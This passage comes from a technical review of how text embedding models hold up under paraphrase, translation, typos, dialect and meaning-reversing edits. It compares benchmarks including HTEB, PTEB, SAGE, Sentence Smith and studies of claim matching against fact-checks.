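| Cross-translation | 16.53 | 16.84 | 4.88 | 4.57 |
| Overall | 7.89 | 6.82 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The overall drop is similar, but the loss from summarization shrinks by almost 80%. Qwen3's summaries are 63% as long as the originals in words, compared with 37% for Gemma's, so they probably keep more of the content. Length does not explain all of the losses, because Gemma's expansions are more than twice as long as Qwen3's but lower scores by only 1.2 points more.

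How the transformations rank by harm depends heavily on which model writes them. Among the six that keep the language, summarization is the most harmful and backtranslation the least when Gemma writes them, but these two swap places with the other model. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.49. So backtranslation does less harm than paraphrase, as the theory of shared words predicts, only with Gemma. Translation causes much larger losses with both models.

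The differences in score drop between Qwen3's and Gemma's rewrites closely follow the differences in their rated quality. Qwen3's rewrites are rated higher for style change and summarization, where they cause much smaller drops, and lower for backtranslation and both kinds of translation, where they cause larger drops. Across all eight transformations, the rank correlation between the two differences is −0.93. The judges were language models, including Gemma and Qwen3, and no people rated Qwen3's rewrites. Still, the pattern suggests that rewrite quality affects the score drops more than its weak correlation with drift implies.

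Using a different language model to write the paraphrases does not remove one possible bias. Embedding models trained on machine-written text may handle machine-written paraphrases better than human-written ones, which would make them look more robust than they are. Frank and Afli suggest comparing embedding models trained with and without such text. Having people write the paraphrases would be a more direct test.

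People also make several kinds of change at once. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation on LLM* (2026) describes tests of language models on questions in the style of English learners, questions with typing errors and questions with both. Results on questions with one kind of change did not consistently match results on questions with both. We don't know whether this also holds for embedding models, because HTEB mostly applies one kind of change at a time.

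### Repeated runs at temperature zero

HTEB's results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. But Gemma generated the texts at temperature zero, where a language model always picks the most probable next token, so the seed should not affect the wording for a given prompt. (This temperature is unrelated to the one in the contrastive loss.) The languages chosen for backtranslation, same-target translation and cross-translation do change between runs, by design.

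Even so, the runs differ slightly for paraphrase and expansion. Kendall's τ between the model rankings in different runs averages 0.95 for paraphrase and 0.93 for expansion, and identical runs would give 1. Frank and Afli do not explain the difference. Rounding on graphics processors can change which of two almost equally probable tokens a language model chooses. The k-means clustering algorithm also starts from random points, so its scores can vary even when the texts are the same.

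The choice of languages has a larger effect. Rankings agree least between runs of same-target translation, with a τ of 0.78. On Banking77, the standard deviation of the total score across runs is 3.1 points for All-MPNet, an English model, but 0.2 for the multilingual Qwen3-8B.

For transformations that don't involve another language, similar scores across runs are weak evidence that other rewrites would give the same score. Replacing Gemma with Qwen3 changes the average drop under paraphrase by 1.6 points. PTEB's six runs are more informative because they used the software's default settings, which normally include some randomness.

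In *The Benchmark Is Not the Construct*, a paper for EMNLP 2026, Afli and Frank build on HTEB to propose a distribution-based protocol for evaluating language technology in general. For embedding models, a useful distribution would include rewrites from people and several transformation models, as well as several seeds.

### The gap between English and multilingual datasets

Models lose about four times as much on HTEB's English datasets as on its multilingual ones, and PTEB has a smaller gap in the same direction. Frank and Afli suggested in PTEB that embedding models, especially high-scoring ones, may be overfitted to the English datasets in MTEB. Such models would rely partly on familiar words, which a paraphrase removes. In HTEB, they tested several other explanations for the gap.

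| Comparison | Drop, English | Drop, multilingual or German | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and transformations | 8.41 | 2.04 | 6.4 |
| All models, without the language family | 4.56 | 2.67 | 1.9 |
| Same four models, all transformations | 5.02 | 1.51 | 3.5 |
| Same four models, without the language family | 4.37 | 2.31 | 2.1 |
| STSB in English and German, 11 models | 14.9 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| STSB in English and German, 5 multilingual models | 7.7 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
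| Only datasets not known to be in a model's training data | 8.84 | 2.10 | 6.7 |

Translation accounts for most of the gap, which shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.9 without it. Translation has such a large effect partly because several models in the English comparison were built only for English.

Comparing the same four multilingual models on both sets removes the effect of the English-only models. Without translation, the four models still lose about 2 points more on the English datasets than on the multilingual ones. But the datasets also differ in task, subject and difficulty. On an Indonesian dataset in the multilingual set, for example, the models score only 49 to 60 on the original texts. This is probably not far above guessing, so rewording can't lower the scores much.

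The German version of STSB has the same task and sentences as the English one. The 11 models lose less in German, but six of them are English-centred and start at an average of only 70.4, compared with 86.3 in English. Four of the five multilingual models lose less in German, while E5-Mistral loses more.

In this test, Gemma produced the German sentences and later rewrote them, and a native speaker checked only a selection. Gemma may change its own German less than it changes English written by people, which would make the loss smaller for reasons unrelated to the embedding models.

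Frank and Afli checked for training overlap using MTEB's records of which datasets each model trained on. If having trained on a dataset inflated the original scores, models should lose more on those datasets. On the English datasets, they lose slightly less, 8.35 points against 8.84 on datasets they had no record of training on. The gap between English and multilingual datasets also remains when datasets with recorded overlap are excluded. However, the records cover only known overlap, so the remaining datasets may still have been in the training data. The comparison also pools different models and includes translation, which can outweigh a small effect of familiarity.

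Each control therefore removes one difference but leaves others. None accounts for how many words Gemma changes in each language, which may differ, and neither benchmark reports this number for languages other than English. If Gemma changes fewer words in Tamil or Hausa, the multilingual losses would be smaller even without any overfitting in English.

### Familiarity with test items

The concern about familiar wording partly comes from research on language models. Frank and Afli cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. It then matched the benchmark scores of GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time. Standard methods for removing test questions from training data did not catch the rewordings.

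In the experiment, training on reworded questions raised scores on the originals, which shows why a high benchmark score can mislead. Because what a model learns about a question can carry over to another wording, an embedding model that had trained on a test item might also do well on its paraphrase. A small drop in score on PTEB therefore doesn't show that a model is unfamiliar with the items.

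According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, 38% of the language model benchmarks it reviewed reuse existing benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk of contamination and memorization. PTEB and HTEB also reuse old items but reword them.

If some models depended on familiar wording much more than others, paraphrasing should change their ranking. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, which is not specific to embeddings, found very stable rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions, with a τ above 0.9. HTEB's average τ for paraphrase on English datasets is lower, at 0.71, but near-ties between embedding models on single datasets could account for much of that reshuffling even if the models overfit equally.

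Jina v5's results on STSB may reflect familiarity with the dataset. It scores 94.8 on the original English sentences, 5.5 points above any other model in HTEB, and loses 11.2 points, the most of the five multilingual models. On the German version, it scores about the same as Qwen3-8B. Training on sentences from the dataset could produce this pattern, but so could being very good at short English sentences. After the transformations, Jina v5's lead over Qwen3-8B in English shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.4, so familiar wording could explain about a third of the lead, while the rest carries over to new wording.

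New English texts would test the overfitting hypothesis more directly. Researchers could collect new questions from bank customers, sort them into the Banking77 categories and have people paraphrase both the new and the published questions. If the two sets were equally difficult but paraphrasing lowered the models' scores clearly more on the published questions, the likely reason would be the models' familiarity with those questions.

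## Small edits that keep the meaning against small edits that change it

PTEB and HTEB measure how embedding models handle changes in wording that keep the meaning, but not whether the models respond when a small edit changes the meaning. Several experiments test this by comparing small edits that keep the meaning with small edits that change it.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the problem with the SONAR embedding model. Two versions of a long sentence about grants differ only in whether funding "may be available" or "may very well be available", and their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

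A fair test needs many such cases, with harmless edits about as small as the harmful ones. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) introduced a dataset built this way, with 6,000 sentence pairs that differ in at most one content word. Some pairs replace a word with a synonym or a misspelling, others use an antonym, and two of the six subsets negate the sentence. Nearly all the words match in every subset, so counting shared words does little to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. Most later tests are less strict about keeping the two kinds of edit similar in size.

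### SAGE: noise, summaries and altered documents

In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) compared five commercial embedding models with four older measures that only compare characters or words. They used biomedical articles, news articles and US bills, each with a summary, and edited every document in six ways.

Three edits keep the meaning. One capitalizes a quarter of the characters at random, one deletes every tenth character, and one replaces four vowels with digits, so that "guitar" becomes "gu1t4r". The other three change the meaning. They include putting all the sentences or all the words in random order, and the paper also mentions negation and altered facts. The benchmark then checks three conditions:

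- Every noisy version is more similar to the original than the summary is.
- The summary is more similar to the original than any altered version is.
- Every noisy version is more similar to the original than any altered version is.

| Measure | Bills | News | Biomedical articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edit distance | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.319 |
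| text-embedding-3-large | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.123 | 0.243 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.047 | 0.229 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

The embedding models score between 0.011 and 0.319, and a plain count of character edits scores higher than all of them, at 0.333. It is unclear what these scores measure, because the paper defines the score in two ways. The main text describes it as the share of documents for which all three conditions hold, while the appendix describes it as the average of the shares for each condition.

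The result for edit distance makes sense only if the score is an average over the three conditions. A news summary has 56 tokens on average and an article has 781, so a summary can match only about 7% of the article. Even an article with its words in random order matches far more than that. Edit distance therefore almost never ranks the summary above the altered versions, and its score would be close to zero if all three conditions had to hold. A measure that always meets one condition and never the other two would score one third on every collection, as edit distance does. The condition it meets is presumably the first, since a misspelled article shares more characters with the original than a short summary does. Goel and colleagues describe the best result as a 67% failure rate, but it looks more like a pass on one easy condition and a failure on the other two.

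The second condition is also disputable. Suppose someone negates one sentence in a long news article. A reader checking whether two texts agree would say the summary is closer to the original, but a reader sorting articles by subject could reasonably choose the negated article, because it still contains nearly everything the original does. There is little reason to expect a model trained for search to rate the summary as closer.

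The lowest scores do show a weakness to severe typographical damage, though they are not evidence about paraphrase. The three shares for text-embedding-3-small add up to only about 0.03, so at least one of the three kinds of noise almost always moved its embedding further from the original than the summary did, even though people can read through the noise and the summary cut more than 90% of the text.

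Another SAGE result seems to favour word counting even more. Goel and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into documents, or removed part of them, and checked whether similarity fell by the right amount. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both, scored 0.905, and the best embedding models scored 0.794. If the inserted text is a proportion p of the original, the "right" similarity is

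1 − p/(1 + p) = 1/(1 + p)

Adding pn new words to a text of n different words gives a Jaccard similarity of n/(n + pn), or 1/(1 + p), which is the same formula the benchmark uses for the correct answer. For removed text, the benchmark's formula differs from Jaccard's, and the best embedding model, embed-v4.0, does about as well as Jaccard.

### Sentence Smith: a paraphrase against an altered original

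Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, avoid the doubtful summary by comparing an altered sentence with a true paraphrase. Their software makes the altered sentence in four steps:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a graph of its meaning, which records who did what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the snake is the biter and the tiger is the bitten.
2. A rule changes one element of the graph, for example by swapping the two animals.
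3. A language model writes a sentence from the new graph: "The tiger bites the snake."
4. Another model judges whether the new sentence contradicts the original. The software discards the sentence unless this model is more than 90% confident that it does.

An embedding model passes if the original is more similar to its paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence. Guessing would pass 50% of the time. This example is hard because the altered sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the paraphrase shares few of them.

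Two people checked 200 altered sentences and judged that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100% of them. They rated 34 to 45% of the sentences as less fluent than the originals. Some sentences also contain garbled names, such as "Klanau" for the town "Klingau". These errors could make the test easier, because a wrong name lowers the similarity regardless of the intended edit.

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models. The table shows how often a model gave the altered sentence at least as high a similarity as the paraphrase.

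| Edit | What changes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | a word becomes its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation | the sentence gains a "not" or similar | 29.2% |
| Role swap | two elements trade places | 20.8% |
| Omission | one element disappears | 10.3% |
| Broader term | "snake" becomes "animal" | 8.7% |

The low failure rates for omissions and broader terms may be partly due to the filter. Replacing "snake" with "animal" rarely contradicts the original, so the filter probably removes most such edits, and those it keeps are unusually blatant.

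The source of the paraphrases matters more than the type of edit. Those from PAWS, a dataset whose paraphrases mostly rearrange the same words, have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.9 to the originals, while those ChatGPT wrote average 0.4.

| Embedding model | Passed, PAWS | Passed, ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5% | 82.0% |
| ember-v1 | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3% | 70.5% |
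| LaBSE | 97.3% | 55.3% |
| SGPT-125M | 76.6% | 38.9% |
| komninos | 91.4% | 32.6% |
| Average of all 29 | 91.9% | 58.3% |

Nearly every model does well on paraphrases that keep most of the words. On freer paraphrases, the average is barely above guessing, and six models do worse than guessing. The komninos model averages word vectors that ignore context, so it can't distinguish a snake biting a tiger from a tiger biting a snake. It still passes 91% of the PAWS cases, so most of those cases don't require understanding the sentence.

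The best models do more than match words, since sentence-t5-large picks the freer paraphrase in four cases out of five. Scores on MTEB, the ordinary benchmark, only moderately predict which models can do this. The rank correlation is 0.54, and cde-small-v1, the best of the 29 models on MTEB, comes 19th here.

### The same edits judged against a translation

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to newer models and more than 275 languages. It compares a translation of an English sentence with both the original sentence and an altered version. A German or Tamil translation shares few words with either English sentence, apart from names, so word overlap helps little in identifying the original. A model has to represent the difference in meaning consistently across languages.

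LaBSE passes 87.9% of the cases on average, and the three sizes of Qwen3's embedding model pass 69.1%, 75.2% and 80.1%. In Sentence Smith, though, LaBSE passed only 55% of the cases with ChatGPT paraphrases. It probably does better here because it was trained to pick out exact translations, which is nearly what this test requires. A much larger model with different training can be less sensitive to small changes.

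Negation is the easiest edit for models to detect in all three of ALEE's text collections. Role swaps, antonyms and broader terms are harder, with no stable order among them. In Sentence Smith, by contrast, negation was among the hardest edits and broader terms were the easiest. The two tests use different models and different filters. ALEE also keeps altered sentences that don't contradict the original, so more of the subtle changes remain. These edits probably have no fixed order of difficulty.

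Accuracy falls by about 15 to 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though only one sentence in the paragraph changes. This is consistent with the prediction that replacing a few words moves the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one. The smaller shift makes the embeddings of long texts more robust to edits that keep the meaning, but it also makes edits that change the meaning harder to detect.

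The percentages also reflect how well a model handles each language. Across languages, accuracy has a rank correlation of more than 0.7 with the amount of text in that language in a widely used pre-training collection. A failure on a Romansh translation may mean that the model represents Romansh badly rather than that it missed the "not" in the English sentence.

### Who did what to whom

In an earlier test of sentence structure alone, *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rewrite sentences in two ways and rate the similarity of each new pair. One set of rewrites changes the structure but keeps the meaning, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The other changes the relations, as when "Tom likes Taylor Swift" becomes "Taylor Swift likes Tom".

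All twelve models' similarity scores agreed poorly with ChatGPT's ratings. Average Spearman correlations ranged from 13 to 23 for changes of structure and from 20 to 42 for changed relations. The largest Sentence-T5 model had the highest average on both sets, and a smaller Sentence-T5 model later ranked first in Sentence Smith.

The low figures for structure are hard to interpret. In the paper's example, both restructured sentences are rated 4 out of 5. If nearly all the pairs deserve the same rating, a model has little order to reproduce, and the correlation will be low even if the model correctly gives them all a high similarity. The figures for relations are more informative because a swap can change the meaning completely. ALEE's role swaps are the closest equivalent for later models, and they remain among the harder edits.

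Zhang, Feng and colleagues also showed why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem. They trained a model on sentence pairs after swapping the relations in the second sentence of each pair, but kept the original human similarity ratings. The model scored 85.2 on the usual STS test, compared with 86.2 after training on intact sentences. A model can therefore do well on that test with almost no reliable training on who did what to whom.

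Adding 10,000 training pairs for each kind of change raised the correlation for relations from 24.9 to 60.1, but lowered the usual STS score from 86.7 to 84.4.

Negation shows a similar pattern. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) found that all-mpnet-base-v2 placed "Global warming is real" closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). They trained the model further to match each sentence with a hedged version, such as one containing "probably", rather than with negated versions. The similarity to the "hoax" sentence then fell to 0.39, and the similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

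The retrained model also did better on NevIR, a search test of sensitivity to negation. Each item has two contrasting queries and one relevant document for each. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. The original model scored 8.1%, presumably because it often ranked the same document first for both queries, and the retrained one scored 40.6%. But retraining also substantially lowered the model's average score on MTEB's ordinary search tasks, from 43.1 to 35.8.

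Whether a model should respond to an edit also depends on the task. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models rather than embedding models, but one was BERT, on which many embedding models are built. For the classification tasks, people relabelled the edited texts, so an edit that changes the correct label counts against a model only if the model's answer doesn't change to match. The table shows how often an edit made one of BERT's correct answers wrong or a wrong one correct.

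| Edit | Finding whom a pronoun refers to | Finding names in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 35.8% | 7.8% |
| Swapped roles | 30.6% | 8.0% |
| Negation | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Spelling | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| Names and items from other regions | 8.0% | 25.1% |

Structural changes matter a great deal for pronouns and much less for names. An embedding model without task instructions uses one vector for every purpose, so no single distance that a negation moves the vector can suit them all. Otmakhova and colleagues also found that using larger models helped more with superficial edits. On maths problems, going from the smallest to the largest Llama 3.1 model cut this instability from 10% to 2% for misspellings, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

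### Reversals and restatements with equal word overlap

Most of these comparisons don't control for the number of words changed. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing many words. If an embedding moves less after the reversal, the model may be insensitive to the change in meaning, or it may be very sensitive to the number of new words.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates meaning from wording by giving each of 20 original sentences four variants: same meaning in similar words, same meaning in different words, opposite meaning in similar words, and opposite meaning in different words. Frias tested seven embedding models, two of them in two configurations each.

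Frias compared edits that reversed a text's meaning but kept most of its words with restatements that kept the meaning in different words. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther, by 2.6 to 10.3 times as much. The reversals had a Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.72, and the restatements about 0.06. When Frias held this overlap equal, the reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

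These embeddings reflect the reversal, but a large change of wording has a greater effect. Frias measured both effects as the probability that a randomly chosen pair of one kind has a higher cosine similarity than a pair of the other kind, where 0.5 is chance. Pairs with similar wording scored higher than pairs with different wording with a probability of 0.975 to 1. At equal word overlap, pairs with the same meaning scored higher than pairs with opposite meanings with a probability of 0.44 to 0.82. The two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90 in direct comparisons of full reversals with paraphrases, both of which kept most of the words.

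The experiment is small, with 80 pairs, a single annotator and short instructions generated by one language model, and its 36 comparisons reuse the same sentences. Its main result still agrees with Sentence Smith, where the same models fell from 92% to 58% when the paraphrases kept fewer words.

In many models, including some strong ones, a one-word edit that reverses a sentence's meaning moves its vector less than a thorough paraphrase does, as the theory of shared words predicted. But models respond to more than words, since shared words alone can't explain the matched comparisons, the best results in Sentence Smith, or the ability to choose between two English sentences by comparing them with a Tamil one. Shared words strongly affect most of these embeddings, and how much meaning affects them depends on the model and its training.

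Word overlap is therefore a plausible cause of the losses in PTEB and HTEB, but this has not been established. To test it there, researchers would have to compare equally faithful paraphrases of the same text that differ in how many of its words they keep.

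## Claims and search queries reworded the way users reword them

People who repost a claim or type a search query make typing errors, use slang, write in dialect and swap names. In tests that imitate these habits, dialect lowers the scores of recent embedding models built on large language models only a little, and typing errors affect them less than they affect older models. Older, smaller models can lose 10 points or more. All of these models remain sensitive to changes in short search queries. On one widely used dataset, replacing a single word with a supposed synonym lowers search scores by about a quarter, although some of the replacements are wrong.

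### Matching edited claims to fact-checks

Fact-checkers often come across claims that someone has already checked. Claim-matching software searches for an existing fact-check that applies to a given social media post. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well this search works after users edit the claim, using six kinds of edit, five of them at two strengths.

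| Edit | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | standard capitalization | the whole claim in capitals |
| Typos and slang | the candidate closest to the original | the candidate furthest from it |
| Negation | one negation | a double negation |
| Replaced names | one name | all names |
| Rewrite by a language model | the candidate closest to the original | the candidate furthest from it |
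| Dialect | African American English, Jamaican Patois, Nigerian Pidgin or Singlish | – |

GPT-4o made all the edits except the changes to capitalization. It received a claim and its matching fact-check, and wrote five candidate versions of the claim. In a separate step, GPT-4o judged whether the fact-check still applied to each candidate, whether the main claim was the same, and whether a social media user might have written it. Candidates that failed were discarded.

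Three members of the team then checked 60 edited claims: 20 with typos, 20 with replaced names and 20 in dialect. They did not check negation or rewrites. Half of the claims had passed GPT-4o's check and half had failed it. The intended edit was present in 96.7% of the 60. All 30 claims that had passed were valid, but so were about 24 of the 30 that had failed. GPT-4o had therefore accepted only 30 of about 54 valid claims, a recall of 55.67% in the paper's calculation. If GPT-4o tends to reject heavier rewording, the remaining claims make an easier test than real posts would.

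The edited claims come from two English datasets. CheckThat22 has 202 test tweets and 14,231 fact-checks, each a statement of about 19 words. FactCheckTweet has 537 test claims and 59,951 full articles of about 680 words, which the software splits into paragraphs. The score is mean average precision over the first 20 results. A claim with one matching fact-check contributes 100 if that fact-check ranks first, 50 if second, and 0 if it is not in the first 20.

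### Losses by type of edit

The table shows how much scores on CheckThat22 drop under the stronger version of each edit. The comparison method, BM25, ranks documents by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight, and does not use embeddings.

| Edit | BM25 | all-distilroberta-v1 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-base | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.0 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
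| Typos and slang | 15.0 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Double negation | 2.6 | −2.4 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| All names replaced | 12.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Rewrite | 0.2 | −5.3 | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| African American English | 9.2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Jamaican Patois | 6.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Singlish | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

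Capitals cause either the largest loss or none, depending on the model's tokenizer. The tokenizer of all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores case, so the model receives the same input either way. The tokenizer of all-distilroberta-v1 treats "apple" and "APPLE" as different tokens. Developers can avoid most of this loss by converting all-capitals text to ordinary case before embedding it.

Jamaican Patois and Nigerian Pidgin lower the eleven embedding models' scores by about 5 points on average, compared with 2 for African American English and 1 for Singlish. GPT-4o's versions in these two dialects also share fewer words with the original tweets. The same two dialects lower scores the most on FactCheckTweet. These larger drops are consistent with the idea that the models rely partly on shared words, but the models were probably also trained on less text in these two dialects.

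NV-Embed-v2 loses at most 2.4 points under any edit on CheckThat22. It scores about 98 on the unedited claims there, finding nearly every fact-check, so the right fact-check is probably much closer to the claim than any other. On FactCheckTweet, which has four times as many fact-checks and much longer ones, it loses 3 points under heavy typos, 3 to 5 under the dialect edits and 13 when GPT-4o replaces all the names. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the model is robust because it is large (7 billion parameters) and its training data includes social media text. They tested only two models of this size, both built on the same language model, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

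### Why rewrites do little harm on CheckThat22

Rewrites by a language model are the edits most similar to the paraphrases in PTEB. On CheckThat22, however, they change the embedding models' scores by only −1.7 to +5.3 points, and most of the models improve. The score of all-mpnet-base-v2 rises by 1.8 points after the stronger rewrites, whereas it fell by about 3 points on average in PTEB. With 185 rewritten claims, a gain of 1.8 points is equivalent to the model ranking the right fact-check first for about three more claims instead of missing it altogether.

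On the other dataset, FactCheckTweet, the weaker rewrites lower the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 by 6.1 points and the stronger ones by 9.2. Averaged over the eleven embedding models, the stronger rewrites lower the score by 3.0 points, about as much as paraphrase does in PTEB. Only the CheckThat22 results therefore contrast with PTEB and need a separate explanation.

Perhaps GPT-4o tidies up noisy tweets, which brings them closer to the wording of a fact-check. Magomere and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing the rewrites to the query rewriting that some search systems use to improve results. Their later experiments, in which GPT-4o puts claims into standard English without seeing the fact-check, are a rough test of this idea. Rewriting unedited CheckThat22 claims this way raises the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 by 0 to 2 points, so tidying could account for all of this model's gain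 from rewrites. The result also means that GPT-4o can reword these tweets without lowering the model's score, even when it hasn't seen the fact-check.

GPT-4o was given the fact-check when it wrote the rewrites, so it may have copied words from it. BM25 would benefit most from copied words, yet its score falls by 0.8 points under the weaker rewrites and 0.2 under the stronger. This is evidence against heavy copying, but GPT-4o could still have copied a few words, since rewording normally lowers BM25's score and a few copied words could have made the drop smaller. GPT-4o was also given the fact-check when it wrote the typos and dialects, and those still lowered scores. Generating the rewrites again without the fact-check would settle the question.

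Names may matter more than either of these. Replacing every name lowers all-mpnet-base-v2's score on CheckThat22 by 9.8 points and BM25's by 12.4. A rewrite probably keeps most names, and few of the other short fact-checks mention the same people and places, so the right one is still easy to pick out. Sentence pairs in STS tests often contain no names. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o changed as many words as Gemma did in PTEB, because the paper's word-overlap figures, except those for dialects, appear to describe single claims rather than averages.

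### Edits that change the claim

Negating a claim changes its meaning, but the same fact-check stays relevant. In one example, "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" becomes "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". A fact-check that compares the two diseases helps with both claims, but its verdict on each may differ. Replacing names can also change a claim. If "a Harvard study" becomes "an Oxford study", a fact-check showing that Harvard published no such study is no longer enough to judge the claim.

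A model can do badly on these edits because it is sensitive to changes in meaning. A single negation lowers sentence-t5-large's score on CheckThat22 by 27.2 points, the largest drop of any model under this edit. The same model did best on the freer paraphrases in Sentence Smith. Its developers used contradictory sentences as hard negatives, which trained it to embed a sentence and its negation further apart. A double negation, which roughly restores the original meaning, lowers its score by only 14.7 points.

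On FactCheckTweet, double negation raises the score of all-distilroberta-v1 by 10.5 points. Magomere and colleagues think this is because phrases such as "It is not true" are typical of fact-checks. Results for negation and replaced names are therefore poor evidence about robustness to rewording, and typos, capitalization, rewrites and dialects are better tests.

### What reranking, training and normalization recover

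Search systems often pass the top results to a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each document together. Magomere and colleagues reranked the top 50 fact-checks with bge-reranker-v2-gemma. For all-mpnet-base-v2 on CheckThat22, reranking raised the score on claims with heavy typos by about 21 points. It also raised the score on the unedited claims, so the loss from typos shrank only from 8.4 points to 4.7.

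A reranker can't recover a fact-check that is missing from the first 50 results, and it can make the ranking more sensitive to edits. A single negation lowers NV-Embed-v2's score by 0.5 points before reranking and by 7.6 points after. On CheckThat22, reranking lowers this model's score under every edit, because the embedding search alone puts the right fact-check first nearly every time. Reranking helps even this model on FactCheckTweet, where the articles are longer.

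The team also tried three ways of improving all-mpnet-base-v2 itself or its input:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on about 1,200 tweets and their fact-checks.
- Distillation trains a copy of the model to give different versions of a claim similar vectors, using about 71,000 pairs of versions.
- Normalization leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4o rewrites each incoming claim in standard English before the search.

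The table shows scores on CheckThat22 before and after the claims were edited, and on a separate collection of 721 messages from WhatsApp tiplines.

| Model and repair | Typos: before | Typos: after | Pidgin: before | Pidgin: after | WhatsApp messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 76 | 68 | 74 | 65 | 52.5 |
| with distillation | 83 | 73 | 81 | 80 | 53.9 |
| with fine-tuning | 90 | 77 | 88 | 80 | 59.8 |
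| with normalization | 77 | 78 | 74 | 73 | 58.0 |
| with fine-tuning and normalization | 89 | 89 | 88 | 86 | 62.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 64.0 |

Fine-tuning raises the score on claims with typos by 9 points, but it raises the score on unedited claims even more, so the gap between them widens from 8 points to 13. Normalization removes the gap but hardly raises the score on unedited claims. Fine-tuning and normalization work well together. Distillation nearly eliminates the loss from Pidgin but leaves a 10-point loss from typos.

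The test on CheckThat22 favours normalization because GPT-4o both wrote the edits and undid them, and its instructions for undoing them list typos, dialect and double negation, with examples. The WhatsApp messages are a fairer test because real users wrote them. Normalization still adds 5.5 points there, fine-tuning 7.3, and the two together 9.6. Distillation adds only 1.4, so little of its benefit carries over. Nobody edited these messages for the test, so the gains show better matching of new material, not necessarily greater robustness to edits.

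None of the repaired versions matches NV-Embed-v2 on the WhatsApp messages, but NV-Embed-v2 is slower and needs more storage. Normalization requires a language model call for every search, and GPT-4o refused to rewrite two claims with sensitive political or religious content.

### How users vary their search queries

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) examines how people vary search queries. It uses a collection in which crowd workers read short descriptions of what a person wants to know and wrote a query for each. After spelling correction, each description had 57.7 different queries on average. The researchers compared pairs of queries for the same description and categorized the differences.

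| Difference between the queries | Share |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase ("cures for a bald spot", "cures for baldness") | 33% |
| One is more general or more specific | 26% |
| One is a full question, the other only keywords | 18% |
| They ask about different aspects of the subject | 17% |
| Word order | 6% |

In 43% of cases, the two queries don't mean exactly the same thing, even though their writers had read the same description. Robustness tests rightly leave these cases out, because a search engine should respond to such differences. The tests therefore cover only part of the variation in the queries that search engines receive.

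Penha and colleagues built ten automatic generators for the meaning-preserving differences and for misspellings, and checked the output by hand. Only about half of the backtranslated queries were valid, partly because many were identical to the original. Replacing a word with its first synonym in the dictionary WordNet produced a valid query in just over a third of cases. One failure changed "what is dark energy" to "what is blackness energy".

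On two datasets, valid variations lowered nDCG@10 by about 20% relative to the original queries. Misspellings lowered it most and changes of word order least. But these systems used BM25 to find candidates and neural models only to rerank them. When BM25 received the original query and only the reranker received the variation, the loss was 9%. More than half of the 20% loss therefore came from BM25's word matching, so the figure is weak evidence about embedding search.

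### Reworded queries in embedding search

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* applies mostly the same generators to eight embedding models that search the whole collection. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, one misspelled word lowers nDCG@10 by about 42% for Contriever, an older model. Three general-purpose models built on large language models, including Qwen3's, lose 6 to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are also built on large language models but trained for queries that require reasoning, lose about 27%.

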